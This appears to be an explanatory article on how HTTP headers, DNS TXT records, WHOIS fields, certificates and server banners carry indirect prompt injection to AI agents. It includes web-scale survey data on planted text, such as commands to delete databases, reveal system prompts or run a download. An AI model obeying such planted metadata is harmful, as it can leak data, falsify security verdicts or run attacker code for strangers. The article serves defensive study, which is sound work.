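# Network and infrastructure metadata as an indirect prompt injection channel for AI agents

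## What is network metadata, and how can it give orders to an AI agent?

Network metadata is the technical text that accompanies a connection, domain name or server, rather than the page or file a person came to see. It includes the headers a web server sends before a page, the records that tie a domain name to a machine, the registration entry that names a domain's holder, and the lines a server adds to its log after each visit. Few people outside technical jobs look at this text, but AI agents read it routinely because their work increasingly involves checking domains, fetching web pages and sorting security alerts.

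Strangers can write some of this text, and it can affect what an agent does next when it reaches the agent's language model. The model may treat the text as an instruction, or it may accept a false claim the text contains. Security researchers call the first case, and often the second, indirect prompt injection.

### Agents, tools and the context window

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. An agent is an LLM that can also call tools, such as a web fetcher, a command line or a cloud account, to carry out a task. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

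According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model in this loop writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, but it never runs anything on its own. Ordinary software outside the model runs the operation and returns the result as text, called the tool output. The model then makes another request or gives a final answer.

The context window holds everything the model can refer to while it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes in this the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the application), every message in the conversation, the tool descriptions, the tool output, and everything the model generates. Most of Anthropic's current models hold up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier turns stay in the window as the conversation grows, so a tool result from the first minute of a long task can still influence the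 model much later unless the software clears or summarizes it.

### Indirect prompt injection

The user's request and the tool output reach the model as parts of one stream of text. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider with no access to the conversation could attack by putting instructions into material that an application was likely to retrieve. They named this indirect prompt injection. The term refers to text that someone plants in material an agent reads on another person's behalf, in order to change what the agent does.

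The paper demonstrated indirect prompt injection against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications built for the study. In Bing, text on a web page affected the model even when the page hid it from human readers. Planted text could also control whether and how an application called other services, so the paper compares processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. Attackers can deliver the text through channels such as web pages, emails and code repositories. A metadata field works the same way as a web page, in that the attacker publishes something and the victim's own software retrieves it.

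A language model may follow instructions in text that it retrieved only as information. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line directing the model to approve it. The model may follow that line as an instruction,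 even though the recruiter considers it data.

Developers use special markers to label the system prompt, the user's words and the tool output in the stream, and companies train models to give tool output the least authority. But these markers only influence the model's prediction, and nothing enforces the boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models attribute a passage to a source largely based on its style, even when the markers indicate a different source.

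Models have difficulty separating instructions from data partly because of how they represent text. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an ordinary model uses the same embedding whether the token appears in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data tokens so that they differ from those of instruction tokens from the first step. Developers can add this change to an existing model without repeating its pretraining, but the surrounding software still has to identify which text is data.

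Bare commands work less well now than they did at the time of the 2023 demonstrations. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early models often followed direct instructions on a web page and that newer ones are less vulnerable to them. Attackers have adapted, and the most effective real attacks that OpenAI now sees resemble social engineering, with a plausible business reason and a claim of prior authorization. A convincing story of this kind is harder to fit into metadata because many of the fields are short.

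### The fields

Every visit to a web page involves an exchange of HTTP headers, short named fields that travel with the content. The client, usually a browser, sends request headers, including User-Agent, a free-text description of itself. The server answers with response headers, which give details such as the file type and how long to keep a copy, and the server's operator can define new ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that browsers process response headers before they parse the page and never show them to the user. An operator can therefore use these headers to address machines without changing anything a human visitor sees.

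The domain name system (DNS) translates names into the numeric addresses of machines. A domain's owner publishes several kinds of DNS records. One gives the address of the web server, another names the mail server, and the TXT record contains free text, which owners mostly use to prove ownership to outside services and to publish rules about email.

WHOIS and its newer replacement, RDAP, are services for looking up who registered a domain or a block of IP addresses. A reply can contain the registrant's name, organization, email address and street address, along with the registration dates and the company that sold the registration. Replies now leave out many of the personal details because of privacy rules.

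A TLS certificate is a file that a server presents so that a visitor's software can confirm it has reached the right host and encrypt the connection. It lists host names, the issuer, the validity period and sometimes an organization. A server banner is a greeting that a network service sends to any program that connects, typically with the name and version of the service's software. An agent can collect banners directly or get them from Shodan and Censys, two search services that scan internet addresses.

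A web server writes a log entry for each event, and so does a web application firewall (a filter that blocks suspicious requests and records what it blocked). These entries often include parts of the request, such as the page address and the User-Agent, so a visitor's text may end up in the defender's logs even if the firewall blocks the request.

These fields differ in who fills them in and whether anyone checks the contents. Some, such as an IP address or an expiry date, can't hold a sentence.

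### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a user has received an odd email and asks an agent about the domain it came from. DomainTools, a company that sells data on domains, offers a tool for this purpose. It reaches the agent through an MCP server, a connector built to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving agents access to outside services. With the details in DomainTools' *MCP tools reference*, a harmless lookup goes like this:

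1. The user types a request to investigate the domain. The client software sends it to the model, together with the system prompt and the descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a single input, the domain.
3. The client passes the call to the DomainTools server. The server gathers what the company's databases hold on that domain and returns it as structured text. The reply can include a risk score from 0 to 100, the registration date, IP addresses, name servers and mail servers, the registrant's organization and contact details, the details of the TLS certificate, and the title of the website.
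4. The client adds this reply to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. (In Anthropic's interface the tool output travels inside a message with the user's role, in a block that carries a tool-result label.)
5. The model processes the question and the record together and generates its next text. Usually this is an answer, for instance that the domain is three weeks old, has a high risk score and deserves no trust. It can also be a further tool call, such as a search for other domains with the same registrant, and then the loop starts again.

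Step three is the first point where a stranger's words enter, since all the earlier text comes from the user, the developer or the tool's vendor. DomainTools calculates the risk score, but the registrant supplied the organization name and the site's owner wrote the title. Another tool in the same set, which looks up historical registrations, returns the raw WHOIS text alongside the parsed fields.

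Suppose the organization field contains a sentence addressed to AI systems instead of a company name. The software passes it through steps three and four exactly as it would a real name, and at step five the sentence is in the context window near the user's question, even though no part of the system has malfunctioned. What the model does next depends on the model, the sentence and the user's instructions.

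DomainTools disputes that its product is open to this. The company states in its *MCP Server FAQ* that it builds all replies by program from its own databases, without generative AI, and that nobody can manipulate them to inject instructions into the model's context. Building replies this way guards against the server making up text, but it doesn't prevent injection, because a program that faithfully copies a registrant's entry will also copy any instruction planted there. The company's own reference lists fields that registrants and site owners write. The FAQ describes strict checks on what the model sends to the server, but no comparable screening of the free text that comes back.

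At least one other vendor assumes the opposite. Its domain-privacy tool is listed in the catalogue of PolicyLayer, a service for setting rules on agents' tools. The tool's description warns the model to treat text in registration fields as data, never as instructions. The tool also returns a category, such as "personal email", instead of the leaked detail. The warning is only more text for the model to read, so it can influence the model but can't force it to comply. Replacing a value with a category keeps the registrant's words from reaching the model, but it only works where the user doesn't need the original value.

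### The WhoisXML API connector

WhoisXML API, another seller of domain data, has built a connector that passes most of the fields above to a model. The launch announcement, CircleID's *WhoisXML API Introduces MCP Server to Bring LLMs Direct Access*, listed 17 of the company's data services, including current and historical WHOIS, DNS lookups and TLS certificates, and named Claude, Gemini and the code editor Cursor as compatible. By March 2026, the company's documentation described 19 tools and a hosted version that needs no installation. The catalogue entry *mcp-whoisxmlapi MCP server* lists 27 tools for version 1.3.10.

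WhoisXML API's *Gemini*, a set-up guide for Google's command-line agent, gives sample questions in plain language, such as a request for a domain's WHOIS data or for any known threats linked to it. One sample asks for a security analysis of 50 domains with their full registration, DNS and certificate data. A single question like this can bring text from 50 different registrants into one context window.

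Most of the guide's sample configurations require a human to approve every call to the connector, though one setting switches this off. Approval is of limited use here because the person approves the lookup before the reply exists. One configuration also installs the connector beside another for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with an access token for the user's account. This pairing matters because, according to OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. A domain lookup is only a source, but an agent that can also change a code repository has a sink as well, and the text of a registration record shares a context window with the tools for changing that repository.

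### Which agents read these fields

Browsing agents are the most familiar kind. Khodayari and colleagues include systems that navigate and operate web pages, chatbots that search the web, and narrow programs that collect product data or watch a page for changes. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had manipulated OpenAI's Atlas browser with a few hidden words soon after its launch, and that OpenAI thought a complete solution was unlikely. Those attacks used documents and links. Some fetch tools pass on only the text of a page, so a browsing agent may not receive the headers.

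Alert-triage assistants help security staff decide which warnings deserve attention. They read log entries and look up the domains and addresses in them. In a product announcement, for example, DomainTools had an AI agent look up a domain linked to malware. These assistants routinely read the metadata of suspected attackers, who have more reason than most people to plant instructions in it.

Penetration-testing agents probe a system for weaknesses with the owner's permission. They read banners, headers and certificates to learn what software a server runs, and nearly everything they read comes from the machine under test. They also usually have a command line and attack tools, so their ordinary work combines the source (untrusted text) with the sink (the ability to run commands).

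Operations agents keep servers and websites running. They check that a site responds, inspect its headers when something breaks and watch for expiring certificates, sometimes with credentials for the live system. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, found that a routine uptime check was enough to expose Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a site's response headers. By default, the models noticed the test headers and did not act on them. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security products for agents, so this result runs against the company's commercial interest.

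## Who writes each field, and what does anyone check?

An attacker can write to most of these fields without access to the victim's systems. Anyone can register a domain, rent a server or send a request to a public website, and each of these lets them supply text of their choice. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), a study of language models that read security logs, assumes an attacker who can send traffic to the defender's public services but has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to alter stored log entries.

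Planted text does harm only if three conditions hold together: the attacker can write the field, the agent's tool passes the field to the model, and the agent's response to it can affect something that matters. A sentence in a response header can't influence an agent whose fetch tool discards headers, for example. The table covers the first two conditions. The third depends on the agent's other tools and on who relies on its answers. ("Domain-data connectors" are services like those of DomainTools and WhoisXML API.)

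| Field | Who writes it | What anyone checks | Room for free text | Tools that show it to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response headers | The site's operator, or a company that hosts or relays the site | Nothing about the meaning | No common maximum; often thousands of characters | Command-line fetchers, site monitors, scanners; some page readers drop them |
| User-Agent | The visitor's software | Nothing about the meaning | No common maximum; often thousands of characters | Log search and alert-triage tools |
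| DNS TXT record | The domain's holder | Nothing about the meaning | 255 bytes per string, several strings per record | DNS lookups, domain-data connectors |
| Reverse DNS name | The holder of the IP address block, or a customer | Nothing, unless the reader also looks the name up in the forward direction | 63 characters between dots, about 250 in all | Network scanners, tools that add host names to log entries |
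| Domain name | The registrant, who can add subdomains freely | The registry checks that the registered name is free and well formed | Letters, digits and hyphens; 63 characters between dots, about 250 in all | Almost all of them |
| WHOIS and RDAP contact fields | The registrant | The registrar checks formats and gets a reply from a contact point | Name, organization and address lines, unless privacy rules hide them | WHOIS and RDAP lookups, domain-data connectors |
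| Domain-validated certificate | A certificate authority, from the applicant's request | Control of every domain name and IP address listed | None beyond the domain names | Certificate monitors, scanners, domain-data connectors |
| Organization-validated certificate | A certificate authority, from the applicant's request | Control of the names, plus the organization's name and address | 64 characters for the organization, 128 for a street address | Certificate monitors, scanners, domain-data connectors |
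| Self-signed certificate | The server's operator | Nothing | No enforced limit | Scanners, internet-wide scan databases |
| Server banner | The service's operator | Nothing | Depends on the protocol and on how much the scanner keeps | Scanners, internet-wide scan databases |

### Headers, DNS records and banners

HTTP has no single maximum length for a header. Mark Nottingham, a co-editor of the HTTP standard, explained on a mailing list in May 2025 that programs and installations set their own limits, including limits on the whole block of headers, so nobody could rely on a number in a specification. Common web software accepts several thousand characters. Unlike most metadata fields, headers therefore have room for a detailed cover story as well as a short command.

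Visitors can likewise write whatever they want in the User-Agent field. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues the headers web services use, mentions an early scheme called Web Bot Auth, which is meant to replace the client's claim about itself with proof. That proof would help a site owner tell a real search crawler from an impostor, but it would not vet the rest of the string.

The DNS provides TXT records for free text. The 1987 standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *TXT RDATA format*, defines them as holding "descriptive text" whose meaning depends on the domain. In 1993 Rosenbaum proposed using them to store any kind of information, partly because this required no change to existing DNS software. A single string can hold 255 bytes, but a record can contain several strings, which software that follows the email-policy standard joins into one.

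Peter Lowe collected the TXT records of a million popular domains for *The joy of TXT* (2023), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. About 58% of the domains had at least one. Just over half of the 765,650 records were codes that prove domain ownership to an outside service. The average record was about 65 characters long, but the longest ran to 7,886, and one record contained an HTML script tag. A long English sentence would be unusual in a TXT record but valid.

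Reverse DNS looks up the name for an IP address. Whoever controls the address block sets that name and can enter one that belongs to somebody else. A careful reader looks up the name and checks that it leads back to the same address. Certificate authorities have long been allowed to accept a reverse lookup as evidence that an applicant controls an address. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that certificate authorities and browser makers have agreed for public websites, require them to stop by 15 March 2027.

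Host names have much less room than TXT records and allow only letters, digits and hyphens. A few hyphenated words still fit, and a domain's holder can create any number of subdomains without asking anyone. Server banners have no such restriction. The operator of a mail server or remote-login service can edit the greeting, so a scanner that records the software's name and version is usually copying the operator's claim.

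### Registration records

WHOIS contact details go through more checks, but these establish less than many readers would expect. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, sets the duties of registrars, the companies that sell names in domains such as .com. Country-code domains have their own rules. ICANN's *Clarifications to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement (RAA) Whois Accuracy Specification* (2015) distinguishes the duty to "validate" data, which means confirming that its format meets the relevant standards, from the duty to "verify" it, which means contacting the registrant and receiving an affirmative response.

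According to ICANN, registrars have 15 days after a registration, a transfer or a change of details to validate the data, which includes checking that the required fields are not empty. Renewing a domain does not by itself trigger another check. These checks, as ICANN defines them, do not cover whether the organization in the record exists or whether the text in that field is even a name.

Piscitello argues in *Domain Name Email Verification is Contact Validation, not Authentication* that answering a verification email proves only that a person or program had access to the inbox at that moment. One investigator told Piscitello about using thousands of email addresses to "validate" accounts on suspected scam sites. The addresses were spread across about 20 domains that all forward to one mailbox. Criminals can do the same, and a script or an AI agent can find the confirmation message and answer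 it.

Since July 2025, certificate authorities can no longer issue a certificate based on a reply from the contact in a domain's registration record. An agent that treats the same record as reliable information about a suspicious domain applies a lower standard than certificate authorities do.

### Certificates

Certificates from public authorities have the most tightly controlled fields. The CA/Browser Forum allows the subject of a domain-validated certificate, the cheapest and simplest type, to contain only a two-letter country code and a copy of one of the names in the certificate's list of alternative names. That list can contain only domain names and IP addresses, and the authority must confirm that the applicant controls each one. An attacker can therefore add almost no text beyond the domain name itself.

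An organization-validated certificate adds the holder's name and location, which the certificate authority must verify. The organization's name can be up to 64 characters long and a street address up to 128. Authorities can no longer include the "organizational unit" field, which used to hold a department's name. They can add other attributes only if they have verified the information independently of the applicant.

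None of this applies to a self-signed certificate, which a server's operator can create without a certificate authority. The operator can write a paragraph in the organization field. Browsers warn users about such certificates, but a scanner will normally record one like any other, since scanners are used partly to find misconfigured servers. The Forum's rules also don't cover certificates that companies issue for internal use. An agent's tool may show the text under the heading "subject" whichever kind of certificate it came from, so a reader who knows only that it came from a certificate can't tell whether anyone checked it.

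### Authentic text can still be hostile

Several of these checks show who published a text or who controls a name, but not whether the text is trustworthy. A text with a valid signature can still contain a false statement or an instruction that the agent should ignore.

DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to the DNS, illustrates the difference. It lets a domain's holder digitally sign the domain's records. *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (Arends, Austein et al., 2005) describes how a resolver, the program that looks up names, checks the signatures. The resolver normally starts with a key for the root of the DNS that it already trusts. It uses that key to confirm the key of the next level, such as .com, then the domain's own key, and finally the signature on the record. If every check succeeds, the record came from whoever holds the domain's key, and nobody changed it on the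 way.

Arends and colleagues call these two services origin authentication and data integrity. Neither service evaluates a record's content. An attacker who owns a domain can sign a TXT record addressed to AI agents, and the signature will be valid because the attacker did publish the record.

Certificates have the same limit, because a swindler who controls a domain can get a certificate for it. All the types that the CA/Browser Forum recognizes give equal assurance of the domain name or IP address, and organization-validated certificates also identify the holder. Since March 2026, certificate authorities have had to check DNSSEC signatures when they test an applicant's control of a domain. This makes it harder to get a certificate for someone else's domain but doesn't affect attackers who use their own.

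Authentication is still useful to an agent's developer because it narrows down who could have written a field. With DNSSEC, an outsider can't alter a bank's TXT record in transit without detection, so the attacker has to take over the bank's domain or use another one. This helps establish whether the bank published the text, but it doesn't give the bank any authority over an agent working for somebody else. That authority comes from the user and the developer, so text in a DNS record should have none, even when the record is signed.

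### Four possible outcomes

If planted text does influence the model, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. There are four outcomes, each requiring different permissions:

- A wrong verdict requires no tool beyond the one that fetched the text. The agent reports that a malicious domain is safe, or that an attack in the logs was routine traffic, and a person or another program acts on the report.
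- A leak requires private material in the context window and some way to send it out. An email tool would do, and so would a web fetcher, since the address in a web request can itself contain data.
- An unauthorized change requires write access to something, such as a firewall rule, a code repository or a cloud account.
- Code execution requires a command line or an equivalent tool. It can include the other three outcomes, because the attacker can then do whatever the agent's account on that machine allows.

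David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't remove the risk from a language model. David C advises judging the possible impact by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

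This measure works well for leaks, changes and code execution but can understate the harm from a wrong verdict. Pandey and Bhujang assume a model that can't run commands, call tools or delete evidence. Such a model can still label an attack benign, leave it out of a summary or recommend that staff take no action. Any of these could give an intruder more time inside the network, which would sometimes be worse than an unwanted change that someone soon notices and reverses.

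### Scripts in the same fields

Attackers could plant active content in registration and DNS records long before language models read them. At that time, they targeted web browsers with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into a page on someone else's website and visitors' browsers run it as though it belonged there.

Ollmann (2008), in *WHOIS Cross-site Scripting*, reported that many registration forms accepted characters that browsers interpret as markup, and that lookup websites displayed the contact details without removing those characters. Ollmann traced the weakness back almost to the start of the modern internet. Some internet providers had added filters, but mainly because registrants were putting links in their address details and breaking the page layout. Ollmann had found the weakness during paid security tests of providers' websites, and the owners fixed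 it quickly once they understood the threat.

Twelve years later, the flaw still existed on four lookup websites, according to *Cross-site Scripting via WHOIS and DNS records on multiple lookup platforms*, a 2020 advisory from Tenable, a company that makes security scanners. An attacker could put a script in a DNS TXT record or in the registrant field of a WHOIS record, and it would run in the browser of anyone who viewed that record on one of the sites. Tenable rated the flaw high severity. It tried on three dates in August and September 2020 to find contact details for the sites, and in October it disclosed the flaw to CERT, a body that coordinates responses to security problems.

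Scanners can have the same fault. In 2014 Tenable reported that its Nessus scanner would copy a script unchanged from a hostile web server's header into a report, and that the script would run when someone opened the report. A programming error had removed a safeguard for about 48 hours, and Tenable fixed it with an update.

An attack follows the same route when the reader is an AI agent. The attacker publishes a record, a third party's service copies it unchanged, and the harm falls on someone who was only investigating. Responsibility is also split among several parties, as before. Ollmann thought the central registries should ideally clean the data so that each lookup service didn't have to, but noted that some registrants might expect to use links and that names in other alphabets complicate any filter. Without central cleaning, fixing one lookup service doesn't protect the users of another.

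Escaping, the fix for cross-site scripting, does not carry over to prompt injection. A browser recognizes a script by a small, fixed set of characters and rules. A website can escape those characters by replacing each with a code that the browser displays as a character and never treats as markup. When a site does this correctly for every field, planted scripts appear on the page as harmless text. David C classes cross-site scripting with SQL injection as a fixable problem.

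English has no such set of characters. An instruction to a model can consist entirely of ordinary words, so a filter that strips out markup leaves it intact. David C similarly warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. A developer could remove every free-text field, but then the agent would lose the company names and descriptions it may need.

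A browser will always run a script that gets through, whereas a model may ignore a planted instruction, and newer models often do. But a script has to suit the page it lands in. Ollmann rated the WHOIS threat as minor partly because each lookup site displayed records differently, so one attack might not work on several of them. A plain English sentence doesn't have to be adapted to each tool and can pass through many of them unchanged.

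Ollmann's other reason for not being very worried was that few people looked up WHOIS records on websites. Ollmann wrote that the threat would be much greater if someone found an exploitable flaw in the command-line WHOIS software that businesses used to monitor registrations automatically. AI agents have since made automated reading of these records more common, and planted text can affect the agents even when the lookup software has no flaw.

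### Is a read-only lookup low risk?

People who set permissions for agents often assume that a read-only tool can't do much harm. PolicyLayer's *whois_lookup*, which is in the same catalogue of agent tools as the domain-privacy entry with the warning, applies this assumption to a WHOIS lookup. It rates the tool "Low Risk" because the lookup retrieves public data, modifies nothing and executes no code. Its recommended rule allows the lookup and blocks the other seven tools on the same MCP server, and it advises that read-only tools are usually safe to allow by default.

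The rating correctly describes what the call does to the outside world, since a WHOIS query can't delete a file or change a registration. But the stated reasons for the rating don't consider the text that the query returns, which is how prompt injection reaches the agent. The entry warns that known attack patterns abuse the kind of access this tool gives an agent, though the warning doesn't change the rating or the rule.

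The three conditions for harm give a better test. Registrants write the contact fields, and the entry lists contact information among the data that a lookup retrieves, so an attacker can write text that may reach the model. Privacy rules hide many of these details, which reduces the chance but doesn't remove it, especially for organizations. It is impossible to tell from the lookup tool alone whether the agent can then do anything that matters. PolicyLayer describes the lookup as typically a step in gathering context "before the agent takes action elsewhere". The recommended rule blocks the other tools on that server, but an agent may also reach a command line or a cloud account by another route.

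PolicyLayer offers stricter settings, including a limit on the number of calls and a requirement for approval. Neither screens the reply, and approval is given before the reply arrives, as with the WhoisXML API connector.

An agent that can only look up records can still return a wrong verdict, as in Pandey and Bhujang's model. It is fair to call the lookup "low risk" if the agent has no other tools and a person checks its conclusion against other evidence before acting. The same lookup tool deserves a higher risk rating in an agent that can also block traffic, close security alerts or run commands.

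## How often do websites address AI agents in their HTTP headers?

Only a tiny share of websites address AI agents in their HTTP headers, and most of those that do are pointing agents to a file or service rather than giving them instructions. Two surveys have measured this using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and their response headers. Khodayari and colleagues searched both the pages and the headers in an October 2025 crawl for instructions to AI systems. Andrews searched only the headers in a September 2026 crawl and counted any header written for an AI system, including harmless ones.

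### Searching 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari's team processed about half of the October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is a full server name, so a company's blog and shop may be two hosts.) They searched for fixed phrases because running a machine-learning detector over that many pages would have taken too much computation. They collected known injection phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then created variants by swapping in other verbs, targets and identities. The final list of 3,963 phrases produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl.

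Many of these were false alarms, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases as attacks. For matches in the body of a page, the researchers extracted 1,000 characters of context and grouped matches with the same phrase, context and position. They inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to identify common kinds of false alarm, applied those labels to similar cases, and reviewed the rest. Two reviewers split the work, and the team cross-checked 200 entries from each. They confirmed 12,075 instances in Common Crawl, or 43% of the matches.

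The researchers accepted all header matches by rule, without this review, reasoning that such phrases are very unlikely to appear in a standard header by accident. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers*, a commentary on the study, objects that the largest category therefore got the lightest checking. The field names offer some support for the rule, because all the header matches were in non-standard fields with names such as X-AI, X-LLM and X-ChatGPT, where an accidental match is unlikely. But the rule doesn't account for the writer's intent, so a researcher's test page counts the same as an attack.

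The phrase list also limited what the study could find. About 99% of the confirmed instances are attempts to replace the model's task outright, but the study searched for phrases that do this, so it was bound to find mostly such attempts. The search would miss most text in other languages, disguised text and the persuasive cover stories that OpenAI now considers the most effective attacks. It would also miss false claims that contain no command. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their counts as a lower bound.

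### The base rate

The 12,075 instances in Common Crawl came from 9,676 pages on 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. At this rate, an agent that fetched 20,000 random pages a day would encounter an affected page about once every six days.

How much planted text an agent sees depends on which sites it visits. The researchers found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and a concentration among those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Rates were elevated for job listing, web hosting and shopping sites, even among some of the more popular ones. An agent that investigates obscure domains for a security team would probably see more planted text than one that reads major news sites.

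Site operators wrote 9,731 of the 12,075 instances the team confirmed in Common Crawl. Most of the others were in material from outside contributors, such as job advertisements, and 220 were in comments and other user posts. Of the operators' instances, 5,408 were in headers, so headers carried at least about 45% of the total. trackr.live says this share can't be recovered from the published data, but the paper gives the 5,408 figure in its discussion of who wrote the text.

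The study's combined data give a higher share. The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan for the same phrases and confirmed another 3,312 instances. This brought the total to 15,387, of which 7,887, or 51%, were in headers. That percentage describes the researchers' collection and can't be read as the header share of the web, for two reasons:

- The team retrieved only snapshots that already matched a phrase, so these have no denominator. Nobody can tell from them how many servers sent nothing of interest.
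- The scanners' results contained proportionally more headers. If 5,408 is the full header count for Common Crawl, the other 2,479 header instances make up about 75% of what the scanners supplied. A larger batch of scanner results would have raised the combined share even if nothing on the web had changed.

The host count has the same problem. The combined data include 2,042 affected hosts, but only 285 of them appeared in Common Crawl. Dividing 2,042 by the 24.8 million hosts in the crawl would overstate the rate about sevenfold.

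A few operators can also account for many instances, because an operator who adds a header to a server's configuration may send it with every page. The operator-written instances in Common Crawl came from 179 hosts, so the hosts that sent the 5,408 header instances averaged at least 30 each.

Two field names, X-AI with 6,535 instances and X-LLM with 1,022, carried 96% of the header text in the combined data. The X-LLM instances were spread over 1,017 hosts. One of the paper's recurring templates, an instruction to repeat a fixed string endlessly, has nearly the same counts, with 1,023 instances on 1,018 hosts. The match suggests that about half of all the affected hosts share one copied configuration or belong to one operator. Overall, 54 templates make up 95% of the instances.

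### What the planted text tries to do

The researchers grouped similar instances and labeled each group by its apparent purpose. An instance could have several labels, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Share of all 15,387 | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
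| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Improve a reputation or promote something | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Most of the disruptive text consists of requests for random numbers, nonsense or extremely long output. A much smaller group of 157 instances contains destructive commands, such as one to delete a database. The bot-detection text is usually an instruction for an AI to include a particular word in its reply, so that a site can recognize an automated form entry or job application. The promotional text includes demands for positive reviews, and 48 instances are meant to help a job candidate. The few attempts at theft are requests for a model to reveal its system prompt or other secrets.

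Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the motives are hard to separate because a website owner who wants to keep scrapers away may do it by asking them to produce useless output. The main targets were crawlers and data scrapers, which suggests that much of this text is part of a dispute over automated copying.

The paper doesn't break these purposes down by header and page body, but its totals set some limits. The disruptive instances and the header instances add up to 16,781, which exceeds the total by 1,394, so at least that many instances are both disruptive and in headers. At most 13 of the 7,887 header instances can be attempted theft. The totals don't show whether most header text is a prank, a protest or a way to protect content. trackr.live adds that a plugin or an intruder, rather than the operator, could have put the text in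 an operator's headers.

### How long the text stays up

The researchers looked in the Internet Archive for earlier copies of each affected Common Crawl page. Of the archived pages, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

These figures show how old the surviving injections were, but not how long a new one is likely to last. The researchers started with pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so they would have missed any removed before then. A later check found more turnover. In January 2026, the researchers loaded pages that had contained injections in ordinary HTML elements, and about 34% of those injections were gone, though some servers may have shown the automated browser a different page. Neither check measured injections in headers separately from those in page text.

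### What AI-directed headers usually contain

Andrews read the headers of 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of the September 2026 crawl, and found 7,959 sites that sent at least one header aimed at AI. On 7,271 of them (91%), at least one header pointed to another resource, such as an MCP server. Nearly all of these sites used a header named x-llms-txt, which points to an llms.txt file. These files describe a website for language models, in a format that the AI company Answer.AI published in September 2024.

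An agent may follow a pointer and read whatever is there, even though the pointer doesn't order it to do anything. According to webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026), the llms.txt specification has no provision for signing, authenticating or cleaning the contents. Andrews advises developers to treat each destination as a new, untrusted source.

So far, few llms.txt files seem to be hostile. Common Crawl tried to fetch nearly 4.9 million llms.txt addresses, and about 12% returned text. Search Engine Journal reports that ten of the files in Common Crawl's study met its strictest test for planted instructions. Signals Corps, the company Andrews works for, found injection attempts in the llms.txt responses of two of 113,457 sites.

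Only 30 of the 7,959 sites sent injection attempts in their headers, and 22 of those sent pranks. Of the 30, 24 again used the X-AI field. *Шутки кончились, пошли эксплойты* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the survey for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes several headers that were not jokes. Two sites supplied an invented 94% rating for a job candidate. Another asked the model to report its name to an outside address. A fourth, the research trap AgentPwn, suggested that the agent run a command that downloads and starts a software package. If the package were malicious, the command could run an attacker's code, but only if the agent had access to a command line.

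The survey found no mass malicious campaign, and Signals Corps rates the current threat from header injection as low.

Some headers were meant to turn agents away. Two sites sent strings named after Anthropic's test triggers in headers with anti-AI names, and a third used its error pages to warn off hacking agents.

A header's name does not reliably indicate its purpose. Andrews found 283 different header names aimed at AI, but 1,709 sites matched the survey's AI keywords without addressing an AI system. A detector that checked only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of those sites. Khodayari's phrases were much more specific than these keywords, so accidental matches are less of a concern in that study.

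### Why 7,887 and 30 are compatible

Most of the difference between the two surveys' headline counts of header injections comes from how they counted, so the drop doesn't show that the practice almost vanished within a year.

| | Khodayari and colleagues | Andrews |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025, plus matches from Censys and Shodan | 217 million responses from September 2026 |
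| Search | 3,963 known phrases, in pages and headers | Any header written for an AI system |
| Counted as injection | Every header that matched a phrase | Headers that tried to give an agent orders |
| Unit | Instances | Sites |
| Header injections | 7,887 | 30 |

The most important difference between the two surveys is the unit they count. If a server sends the same line with 1,000 pages, the first survey can count 1,000 instances, while the second counts one site. The first sample also contained more than five times as many pages, even excluding the scanner results.

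The definitions differ too. Khodayari's team counted notices about copyright and personal data as injections if they matched a phrase on the list. Andrews's survey found thousands of sites because it started with a much wider category. Andrews then separated the few sites that contained instructions from those that contained pointers or recorded the type of visitor.

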